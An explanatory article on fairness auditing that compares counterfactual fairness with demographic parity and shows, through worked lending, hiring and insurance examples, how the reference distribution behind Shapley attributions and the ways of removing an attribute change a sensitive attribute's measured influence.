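# Counterfactual Fairness and Shapley Values: Choosing the Reference Distribution for an Audit of Sensitive-Attribute Influence

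## What does it mean for a sensitive attribute to influence a model?

Banks, insurers, employers and universities use machine learning models to score people, and many regulations prohibit them from basing decisions on characteristics such as race or sex. A fairness audit checks whether such a characteristic influences a model's output, and most of the difficulty is in defining "influences".

According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), US creditors have to ensure fairness without collecting or using information about race. A lender's model might therefore exclude an applicant's race but include the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and race affects which college people attend. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest used such a variable, the "Cohort Default Rate", and that its model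 was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants without using race as an input. Under one definition, race has no influence on the score because it isn't an input. Under another, race influences the score if Black and White applicants receive different scores on average. Under a third, race influences an applicant's score if she would have received a different score had she been of another race, taking into account how that would have changed other things about her, such as which college she attended. Researchers have formalized all three definitions, and they can give different answers for the same model. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, compare a person with a set of reference people, and the choice of those people determines which definition an audit tests.

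The protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic that a decision should not unfairly depend on, such as race. Someone has to decide which characteristics qualify, because no calculation can identify them. X denotes the remaining features, Y the outcome that the lender wants to predict (default, for example), and Ŷ the model's prediction.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about A. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of home address, which often predicts race fairly accurately. Some writers, such as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, reserve the word for features that nobody can objectively justify using, such as a job candidate's hobbies. The broad sense suits an audit better because an auditor can establish that a feature carries information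 about race before deciding whether its use is justified.

Under the simplest definition, fairness through unawareness, a model is fair as long as it does not receive A. The lender's model meets this definition, but the definition ignores proxies. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) object in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the other features can contain the same discriminatory information in a less obvious form.

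Demographic parity is instead a condition on outputs, and holds when predictions have the same distribution in each protected group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). An auditor can check it with only the scores and group labels, which is a large practical advantage. But a decision rule can satisfy parity and still use the attribute in a very unfair way, and explaining how requires some causal concepts.

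### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model contains observable variables, such as race, college and income, and background variables U, which nobody observes and which no observable variable causes. It also has one equation for each observable variable, which calculates that variable from its direct causes and some of the background variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and cannot contain loops. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following one or more arrows. In the lender's case, college and the college's default rate recorded in the applicant's file are both descendants of race.

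An intervention on a variable A, usually written do(A = a), replaces its equation with the fixed value a. This differs from conditioning, which means looking only at the people who already have A = a.

Makhlouf and colleagues show the difference with an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. The attribute under suspicion is whether a teacher's class began the year with low or high marks. The school's neighborhood affects both the marks and the firing decision. Of the teachers with weak classes, 5.8 percent lose their jobs, and of the teachers with strong classes, also 5.8 percent, so demographic parity holds. But most weak classes are in poor neighborhoods, where the system fires hardly anyone. Now intervene. Give every teacher a weak class, leave the schools where they are, and the firing rate is 13 percent. Give every teacher a strong class and it is about 4.4 percent. In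 rich neighborhoods the system fires 25 percent of the teachers with weak classes and about 7 percent of those with strong ones, and the group comparison misses this because few weak classes are there. (In poor neighborhoods the gap is small and runs the other way, 1 percent against 2.)

Experimenters cannot assign a person's race, and some statisticians conclude that race therefore cannot be a cause. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a set of narrower changes. Some of these can be made one at a time, as when experimenters swap the names on job applications, even if nobody could make them all together.

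Interventions describe populations. A counterfactual concerns one person, and computing it takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to infer her background variables U.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the alternative value.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations again with her own U, and read off the result.

The inferred U is what makes the answer about her and not about some other member of the other group.

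### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute value a,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that A can take. Here Ŷₐ(U) is the prediction that results when an intervention sets A to a and the background variables stay as they are. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same applicant, and those facts serve to infer her U. The left side is then the prediction in the actual world. The right side is the prediction in a world where her protected attribute had been a′ and everything that the attribute causes had changed accordingly. In words: the prediction for a person would be the same had their protected attribute been different.

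Kusner and colleagues apply their fairness criterion to individuals rather than only requiring the average prediction to be equal under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). A model could meet that weaker requirement while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half.

Their Lemma 1 gives the simplest way to meet the definition. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A. This is because changing A and rerunning the equations can alter only A's descendants, so the non-descendants keep their distribution, and so does anything computed from them.

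The lemma does not rule out a fair model that uses a descendant of A, but A's overall effect on the prediction must then cancel out, which takes luck or deliberate construction. The lemma also permits some proxies. A mother's race carries a great deal of information about her child's race, but it is a cause of the child's race, not a descendant, so a model that scored people by their mother's race would pass. Kusner and colleagues reply that the choice of A would then be at fault, and that the mother's race should normally be protected too. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, argues more firmly in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the definition leaves this value judgement to people.

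A more practical problem is that race and sex affect so much that few non-descendants remain. Kusner and colleagues had this problem with a survey of 21,790 US law students, where the task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex biased both the exam scores and the earlier grades, which left no usable feature. So they estimated the part of each score that race and sex accounted for, subtracted it, and predicted from the remainder. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for a model without race and sex, and 0.918 for the model built on remainders. Under their causal model, the predictor that left out race and sex still gave different predictions when race changed. The loss of accuracy is small, and somewhat hard to interpret, since they thought the first-year grades were biased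 as well.

People also disagree about whether a model is unfair whenever it uses a descendant of the sensitive attribute. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3 percent of the men and 34.6 percent of the women who applied for graduate study, but individual departments admitted the two sexes at about the same rate. More of the women had applied to selective departments. An effect of sex that runs through choice of department may be acceptable if applicants chose freely, but perhaps not if upbringing steered women toward crowded fields, as the analysts who first studied the figures concluded. Kusner and colleagues' basic definition exempts no causal path, but they sketch a path-specific variant for people who want to exempt some.

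Descriptions of counterfactual fairness often omit that last point. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a loan decision that stays the same when race or gender differs, "provided all other attributes remain constant". The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes changing only the protected attribute, with "everything else remaining equal". Both give the correct formula underneath, but their descriptions contradict it. *Fairness*, a module in Google's machine learning course, goes further and teaches the idea as a comparison between two different applicants who are "identical in all respects" except group membership.

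Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on A, and let A's descendants change with it. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) correctly warns that changing the sensitive attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual sample. If all other features were held fixed, a model that never receives A could not change its output, so every such model would count as counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness would then reduce to fairness through unawareness, the definition it was meant to replace. In a loan example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), gender influences job opportunities and hence income, so the applicant's counterpart of another gender would probably have a different income.

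### A running example with three models

The definitions give different results even in a very small example. Let A be 0 or 1 and the background variable U be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. The only other feature is X = 2A + U, so belonging to group 1 raises X by 2, and everything else about the person moves it up or down by 1. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, with X equal to −1 or 1 in group 0 and 1 or 3 in group 1.

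The lender can choose among three scoring models. The blind model outputs X and never receives A. The direct model outputs A + X. The compensating model outputs X − 2A.

For an applicant with A = 1 and X = 3, abduction gives U = 3 − 2 = 1. Action sets A to 0, and prediction then gives X = 0 + 1 = 1. So in the counterfactual world she has A = 0 and X = 1.

| Model | Formula | Actual score | Score had A been 0 | Change | Counterfactually fair? |
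|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | X | 3 | 1 | −2 | No |
| Direct | A + X | 4 | 1 | −3 | No |
| Compensating | X − 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The compensating model is also counterfactually fair for the other applicants, because X − 2A equals U, which is not a descendant of A. Lemma 1 therefore applies even though A appears in the model's formula.

The blind model is not counterfactually fair, and neither is any other score based on X alone, unless it ignores X too. A person with U = −1 has X = −1 in group 0 and X = 1 in group 1, so a fair score must be the same at −1 and 1. A person with U = 1 has X = 1 in group 0 and X = 3 in group 1, so the score must also be the same at 1 and 3, which means everyone gets the same score. The lender needs A to distinguish an applicant from group 0 with U = 1 from an applicant from group 1 with U = −1, because both have X = 1.

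Kusner and colleagues use the same structure in a car insurance example. Aggressive driving (U) causes both accidents and a preference for red cars (X). People of a certain race (A) also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car color alone will overcharge people of that race. If the equations are linear, an ordinary regression on both color and race predicts a multiple of U, because the coefficient on race exactly cancels the part of color that race explains. The prediction is then fair even if the insurer didn't intend it to be. If race or car color had its own effect on accidents, the same regression would still depend partly on race, and including race in the regression would not make it fair.

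The "all else constant" misreading reverses two of the three verdicts. If A is set to 0 while X stays at 3, every model gives a score of 3, which is no change for the blind model, a fall of 1 for the direct model, and a rise of 2 for the compensating model. An auditor would therefore clear the blind model and report the compensating one. These changes are direct effects, because only the A input changes, whereas the table shows total effects, which include the response of X to A. Holding X at 3 also describes a person who cannot exist in this world, since A = 0 and X = 3 would require U = 3.

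Demographic parity, by contrast, happens to agree with counterfactual fairness on all three models. The blind model's average score is 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, and the direct model's averages are 0 and 3. The compensating model gives scores of −1 and 1 with equal probability in both groups. Agreement of this kind led Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) to argue, in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, that the two definitions are basically equivalent. In his rebuttal, Silva grants that counterfactual fairness implies parity in simple set-ups, though not in general (the model that scores people by their mother's race is a counterexample). He shows that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness even in simple set-ups.

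His argument carries over to the running example. Suppose that X equals U in group 0 but 2 − U in group 1. The data look the same as before, with X at −1 or 1 in group 0 and at 1 or 3 in group 1, and the compensating model still satisfies demographic parity. But the applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 now has U = −1, so her X would have been −1 in group 0. The compensating model gives her a score of 1 but would have given her −1 in group 0, so it is no longer counterfactually fair. Even an experiment that assigned A at random could not show whether this equation or the original one holds, because we would observe only one value of X per person. We stipulated that X = 2A + U in the running example, but an auditor of a real lender has to assume an equation for X.

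## Why does a Shapley attribution depend on the reference distribution?

In the running example, we changed one applicant and read off her new score. Shapley values instead divide the score she actually received among her features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees comes to work. When employee i joins the set S, profit rises by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), her marginal contribution. This can depend heavily on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the employees could arrive:

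φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

Here d is the number of employees, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order. With two employees there are only two orders, and the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ].

Four axioms single out this formula. N stands for the full set of players.

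- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of her shares in those games.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch why only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Consider a game with value 1 if every member of a team K is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives 0 to every player outside K, and efficiency and symmetry then give each member 1/|K|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity determines the attribution for all of them.

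To apply the formula to a model, we treat the features as players and the model's prediction as v(N). Defining v(S) for smaller sets is harder, because a scoring model needs a complete row of inputs and cannot run with, for example, the income missing. We therefore have to choose a value function, a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. The axioms don't determine this choice, since they apply only once v is defined. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) therefore find many different Shapley values for the same prediction, each the unique solution for its own v, and conclude that the uniqueness theorem does little to justify any of them.

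### What stands in for a missing feature

One option is to train a separate model for every subset of features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists several methods that do this, and others that substitute zeros or blur parts of an image. But as Chen and colleagues point out, retrained models are hard to accept as an explanation of the original one. An auditor wants to know about the model the lender uses.

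The usual solution is to keep the model and fill in the absent features with values from other people. Let x be the person whose prediction we want to explain, r a reference person, S the set of known features and T the set of absent ones. Then f(x_S, r_T) is the model's output for a row with x's values for the features in S and r's values for the features in T. The main value functions differ in where r comes from. We write R for a randomly drawn reference and E for the average over draws.

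| Value function | v(S) | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | f(x_S, r_T) | One chosen row r |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, R_T)] | A random member of the population, whatever her values for S |
| Product of marginals | E[f(x_S, R_T)] | A separate random member for each absent feature |
| Uniform | E[f(x_S, R_T)] | Any possible value, all equally likely |
| Conditional | E[f(x_S, R_T) given R_S = x_S] | A random member who shares x's values for S |

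Using a single reference takes little computation, but someone has to choose it. People often look for a neutral row, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has one. Chen and colleagues show the danger of a careless choice, using a model that predicts from height, weight and gender, with a row of zeros as the reference. If the data code men as 0, the reference row describes a man, so a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, the reference row describes a woman, and the same man's gender receives −10 from an equivalent model. An average row avoids this problem, but its gender is a fraction between male and female that no person in the data has.

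Uniform sampling can give a large attribution to a feature whose value is ordinary, though it too looks neutral because it favors no value over any other. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) tried it on a model that predicts from census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000. The person they examined had no capital gains, like over 90 percent of the people in the data. Uniform sampling gave capital gains an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 under marginal sampling. A number drawn uniformly from the whole range of capital gains is almost never zero, so uniform sampling compared this person almost entirely with hypothetical people who had capital gains.

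Conditional sampling keeps the composite rows realistic, but it needs people who match x, and for continuous features there may be none. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case in which nobody else in the data shares any of x's exact values. Once any feature is known, the only match is x herself, so v(S) equals her actual prediction for every non-empty S. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same share, regardless of the model. In practice, analysts count near matches (such as heights within a fraction of an inch) or fit a second model to estimate the conditional averages, so the attribution also depends on those choices.

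Most people know these methods as SHAP, but the name covers more than one value function. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP with the conditional value function. But KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from the same paper, draws absent features from the marginal distribution, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In software, the marginal version is often labelled "interventional", on the argument that overwriting a model's input is an intervention on that input.

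### The hiring example

An example from Merrick and Taly shows how much the choice of reference distribution matters. A moving company scores applicants from 0 (do not hire) to 1 (hire) on two features: whether they are male and whether they lift well. The setting comes from Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 paper *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, which also introduced the product-of-marginals approach. They chose it because the two features are correlated but legally very different. A company may be able to defend hiring by lifting ability as a business necessity, but not if the system is really using gender.

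| Male | Lifts well | Share of applicants | Men-only model | Men-who-lift model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Take a man who lifts well. Both models give him a 1. For the men-only model, the four ways of sampling give these values and attributions:

| Sampling | v(∅) | v(male) | v(lifting) | v(both) | Attribution to male | Attribution to lifting |
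|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under conditional sampling, the expected score is 0.9 before anything is known about him, because 90 percent of applicants are men. Learning that he is male raises it to 1, and so does learning only that he lifts well, since every good lifter in this population is a man. The fact learned first is therefore credited with the whole 0.1 increase, and the second with none. Each fact comes first in one of the two orders, so each has an average attribution of 0.05, even though the model does not use lifting ability.

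Under marginal sampling, learning that he lifts well doesn't change the expected score, because his sex is still drawn from a random applicant, who is male with probability 0.9. Being male is therefore worth 0.1 in both orders, and lifting is worth 0. Uniform sampling also draws sex independently of lifting, but it draws women half the time. The starting score drops to 0.5, and being male is now worth 0.5. The model and the man are the same in both cases, so the attribution rises from 0.1 to 0.5 only because the references include more women.

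The men-who-lift model requires both features:

| Sampling | v(∅) | v(male) | v(lifting) | v(both) | Attribution to male | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The conditional v(male) is 0.5/0.9, the share of men who lift well, whereas the marginal v(male) is 0.5, the share of all applicants who lift well. The product of marginals draws sex and lifting separately, which lowers the starting score to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It also makes 5% of the references women who lift well, although the population contains none.

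This model treats its two inputs identically, and the man has a 1 for both, but only uniform sampling gives them equal attributions. The symmetry axiom applies to the value function, not the model, so the other three methods can give unequal attributions without violating it. Under those methods, v(male) and v(lifting) differ because men are more common among the applicants than good lifters are. The dummy axiom also applies to the value function, which is why lifting could get credit from the men-only model without violating that axiom.

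Merrick and Taly consider the equal split of 0.05 and 0.05 misleading about fairness because it hides that the men-only model relies entirely on sex. Chen and colleagues view conditional sampling more favorably, since spreading credit over correlated features can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a protected attribute. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the conditional and marginal versions coincide when the features are independent, so the disagreement arises only when features are dependent.

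### Attributions as averages of single comparisons

Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 gives a simpler way to see where these numbers come from. Suppose the references come from any fixed distribution, in which row r has probability P(r). Write v_r for the value function with the single reference r. Then, for every set S,

v(S) = Σ P(r) · f(x_S, r_T) = Σ P(r) · v_r(S), summed over all rows r.

So v is a weighted sum of single-reference games, and the weights are the same for every S. By the linearity axiom, the attributions are the same weighted sum:

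φᵢ(v) = Σ P(r) · φᵢ(v_r).

A Shapley attribution against a reference distribution is the average of the attributions against its individual members. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains the same result for marginal sampling, and notes that for a linear model, though not in general, comparing only with the average row gives the same answer.

The hiring example has only four possible references, so the average is easy to check. Each pair below gives the attributions to male and to lifting for the man who lifts well.

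| Reference | Men-only model | Men-who-lift model | Weight: marginal | Weight: product of marginals | Weight: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts poorly | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, lifts well | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts poorly | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, lifts well | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For the men-who-lift model, marginal sampling gives male an attribution of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 and lifting an attribution of 0.1 × ½ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45, as before. The other weights reproduce the other rows.

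Conditional sampling does not fit this form because linearity requires one set of weights for the whole game, and the weights in conditional sampling change with S. When nothing is known about the man, his possible references are all the applicants, with weights 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.5 in the order of the table. Once his sex is known, they are only the men, with weights 4/9 and 5/9. Once his lifting is known, the only references left are other men who lift well.

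If a model ignores a feature, swapping that feature's value never changes the output. The feature therefore gets zero attribution against each individual reference, and zero in any weighted average of them (Merrick and Taly, Proposition 2). The men-only model ignores lifting, but conditional sampling gives lifting an attribution of 0.05, so no fixed reference distribution can reproduce that result.

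### Compared with whom?

The decomposition makes each attribution a contrastive explanation of why a person got their score, compared with a specific group of people. Merrick and Taly therefore argue that the reference distribution should be chosen deliberately, not treated as an implementation detail. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For instance, a student who receives a B+ from grading software probably wants a comparison with the work that received an A−, not with every submission in the course.

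The reference distribution strongly affects the attribution for a protected attribute A. Only reference people whose value of A differs from x's can contribute to it, because swapping identical values changes nothing. In the men-only model, marginal sampling gives the man's sex an attribution of +0.10 because women are 10 percent of the applicants. A woman scored by the same model gets −0.90 for her sex, because 90 percent of her references are men and each comparison with a man contributes −1. The rule discriminates against women to the same extent in both calculations, but an auditor who looked only at men's attributions would find a small effect.

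The choice of reference can even remove a sensitive attribute's measured influence entirely. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation of a borrower's rejection might compare her with a reference who matches her on everything she cannot change, so that all the attribution goes to features she can change. This is useful to someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but in a fairness audit it would set the attribution for race to zero for every model, including one that rejects people solely because of their race.

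Real lending data show smaller shifts of the same kind. Merrick and Taly trained a model on Lending Club data to predict default, and examined a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of 0.28 would have led to rejection. When the reference group was all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to 0.00. When the reference group was accepted applicants only, whose average score was 0.05, recent accounts received 0.11 and the other three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set of attributions would think that income had nothing to do with the rejection.

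Changing the reference distribution can also change the sign of an attribution. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) considers a rejected applicant with two features and tries four sets of references: the whole training set, people with a different true label, people for whom the model predicts a different outcome, and similar people whom the model would accept. One of the applicant's features appears to protect against rejection when the reference is the whole training set, but contributes to the rejection when the reference is similar accepted people. The paper calls this last set "counterfactuals", meaning nearby inputs with a different decision, not what the applicant would have been like had her race been different. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) narrows the comparison further, to one explicit reference per prediction, which an analyst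 can select the way appraisers select comparable homes, by sale date, location, size and condition.

Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's influence, because comparisons in opposite directions cancel. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. Yet the hour was the most important feature in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. It contributed +140 against a cluster of references with low predicted rentals and −247 against a cluster with high predicted rentals. With the decomposition, an auditor can examine these comparisons separately and put a confidence interval on their average.

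Two runs of the same software on the same model can therefore give different attributions without either being wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that replacing the references, usually called the background dataset in software, changes the distribution the method approximates. If the new dataset represents a different population, more computation will not make the attributions match.

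Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without its value function an "underdetermined quantity", and propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. Item R3 asks for the reference point or distribution, where the references came from and how many there were. R4 asks for the value function. The other items cover:

- the model and the exact output under study, such as a probability or a class score (R1)
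- what counts as a feature and how the analyst grouped features (R2)
- how the method samples sets of features, and which axioms it satisfies (R5 and R6)
- approximation error and random seeds (R7)
- a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomized, and a measure of faithfulness or stability (R8 and R9)
- known failure modes that apply (R10)

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. Its sample report, for a credit-risk model with 14 features, lists the training distribution and 1,000 reference samples under R3, marginal sampling under R4, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio under R10. Another researcher could repeat the calculation from these details, but R3 does not require an explanation of why those references suit the question. An audit of race or sex would also need to report each group's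 share of the references, because the same men-only model gives a man an attribution of +0.10 or +0.50 depending on the share of women among them.

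## How does removing an attribute differ from intervening on it?

A lender who is worried about race can take it out of a model in several ways, and an auditor who wants to see what race does to a score can change it in several ways. People describe all of these as "removing" race or "controlling for" it, but they give different answers even for the small models of the running example. Five operations are easy to confuse:

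1. Deletion: delete the A column and train a new model on the remaining features.
2. Population averaging: keep the trained model, score each applicant once with every possible value of A, and average the scores, weighting each value by its share of the population.
3. Conditional averaging: do the same, but weight each value of A by its share among people who have the applicant's other features.
4. Input change: overwrite A in the row that goes into the model, and leave the rest of the row alone.
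5. World intervention: change A in the causal model, let its descendants respond, and score the person who results.

Deleting the sensitive attribute A, or averaging over it in either of the two ways, produces a new scoring rule that doesn't use the applicant's A. Changing A only in the input, or intervening on A in the world, keeps the original rule and gives an applicant a second score to compare with her actual one.

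Shapley values also use these averages. When A is the only absent feature, the marginal value function returns the population average and the conditional value function returns the conditional average.

### Five operations on a fair model

The compensating model, X − 2A, is a useful test because it is already counterfactually fair. It outputs U, which A does not affect.

Population averaging is the easiest to calculate. Half the applicants have A = 1, so the average of X − 2A over A is X − 1.

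Conditional averaging uses the share of group 1 at each value of X. Everyone with X = −1 is in group 0, everyone with X = 3 is in group 1, and the applicants with X = 1 are evenly split. The averaged scores at −1, 1 and 3 are therefore −1, 0 and 1, or (X − 1)/2.

Suppose the lender deletes the attribute by training a new model to predict the old scores from X alone. The applicants with X = −1 all scored −1, and those with X = 3 all scored 1. Among those with X = 1, half scored 1 and half scored −1, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0. The new model is again (X − 1)/2.

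Now take the applicant with A = 1 and X = 3, who would have had X = 1 in group 0.

| Scoring rule | Formula | Her score | Her score had A been 0 | Total effect of belonging to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X − 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After deletion | (X − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After population averaging | X − 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After conditional averaging | (X − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the protected attribute has made a fair model unfair. The term −2A cancelled the 2 points that belonging to group 1 adds to X, and without it some or all of those points remain in the score.

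The world intervention reproduces the original row of the table, so her score stays at 1. An input change leaves X at 3 and raises her score to 3, as in the "all else constant" misreading.

Kusner and colleagues explain in their supplement that two people with the same X but different A must have different U. The compensating model should score them differently, because it is meant to measure only U. The gap between their scores reflects this difference in U, and neither person would have received a different score by belonging to the other group.

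*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, warns that the same flip on real data leaves an applicant with the zip code, employment sector and education of her original group.

Removal does not always make things worse. Here is the total effect of belonging to group 1 for all three models:

| Model | Original | After deletion | After population averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
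| Blind: X | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct: A + X | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Compensating: X − 2A | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Population averaging removes the A input's contribution and leaves the weight on X unchanged. That weight is 1 in all three models, so each ends up with a total effect of 2. Deletion removes only part of the A input's contribution, because X then carries some of it. That contribution favors group 1 in the direct model and corrects for an advantage in the compensating model, so deletion keeps some of the favoritism in the first and some of the correction in the second. Deletion is therefore worse than averaging for the direct model and better for the compensating one. To know which case applies, a lender has to know whether A affects X, and how much.

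### Why retraining matches conditional averaging

Deletion and conditional averaging gave the same formula, and this was not a coincidence. Let T be whatever the new model has to predict, and g(x) its prediction for people with X = x. The expected squared error for those people is

E[(T − g(x))² | X = x] = Var(T | X = x) + (E[T | X = x] − g(x))².

The model can't do anything about the variance, so the error is smallest when g(x) = E[T | X = x]. The law of total expectation then splits this average by group:

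E[T | X = x] = Σ E[T | X = x, A = a] · P(A = a | X = x), summed over all values a.

If T is the old model's score f(A, X), the first factor is f(a, x), and the sum is the conditional average. A lender would usually retrain on real outcomes Y instead of old scores, but the result is the same if the old model gave the best possible prediction of Y from X and A.

The match is exact only for a model that reaches the minimum. *Explaining by Removing* proves the same equivalence for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, again assuming every model is optimal. Models trained on limited data will match only approximately.

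The important factor is P(A = a | X = x), the probability that an applicant belongs to group a given her other features. Minimizing the error produces an estimate of this probability without anyone programming it. If X reveals A completely, every probability is 0 or 1, and the retrained model gives each applicant the same score as before.

The men-only hiring model from the previous section illustrates this guess. Suppose the company deletes sex and retrains on the old decisions. Every applicant who lifts well is a man, so good lifters score 1. Poor lifters are 80 percent men, so they score 0.8. The old model ignored lifting ability, but the new one rewards it, only because it is evidence of being male. Population averaging would instead give everyone 0.9.

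In the actuarial literature, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, call E[Y | X, A] the best-estimate price and E[Y | X] the unawareness price. They derive the same sum and identify the inference of A from X as proxy discrimination. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, study the usual alternative, the discrimination-free price. It applies population averaging to the best-estimate price by replacing P(A = a | X = x) with fixed weights, typically the population shares. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes this premium as an interpolation between the best-estimate premiums for men and women. The unawareness price also lies between those two, but it moves toward the men's premium when a policyholder's other features suggest a man.

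Zhang and colleagues write that the discrimination-free price removes both the direct and indirect effects of a sensitive attribute. "Indirect" here must mean the inference of A from X. It cannot include the effect of A on X, because the compensating model had a total effect of 2 after population averaging.

In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, expected claims depend only on a feature X₁, which is correlated with the protected attribute. The best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices all equal X₁. Lindholm and colleagues consider this price non-discriminatory whether the correlation is causal or purely statistical, but counterfactual fairness would treat the two cases differently. If the attribute causes X₁, the price fails counterfactual fairness, just as the blind model does.

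Population averaging also requires someone to train a model that includes A, which can be difficult in practice. An EU directive prohibits insurers from using gender as a rating factor, and privacy rules often prevent them from accessing such attributes. Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party hold a deliberately noisy version of the attribute and estimate the prices for the insurer. Averaging can also require scores for people who don't exist. In the running example, it needs a score for A = 0 and X = 3, and no data could show whether a trained model gets that score right.

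### Red cars

In the car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues, a linear regression of accidents (Y) on car color (X) and race (A) was fair because it recovered aggressive driving (U). Their algebra also shows how much harm deletion does. Write the equations as

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

The full regression gives color the weight γ/β and race the weight −αγ/β. If the insurer deletes race, the weight on color becomes

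λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)).

This is not zero, and changing a driver's race now changes her predicted accidents by λα. With α = 2, β = γ = 1 and the variances of the running example (1/4 for A and 1 for U), λ is 1/2 and the effect is 1, as in the first table.

The effect is small when race barely influences color. It is also small when race almost entirely determines color, because color then contains little information about aggressive driving and the regression gives it little weight. For a linear regression, the effect is largest when race and aggressive driving account for equal shares of the variance in color, as they do in the running example.

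### Zip codes, and a proposed remedy

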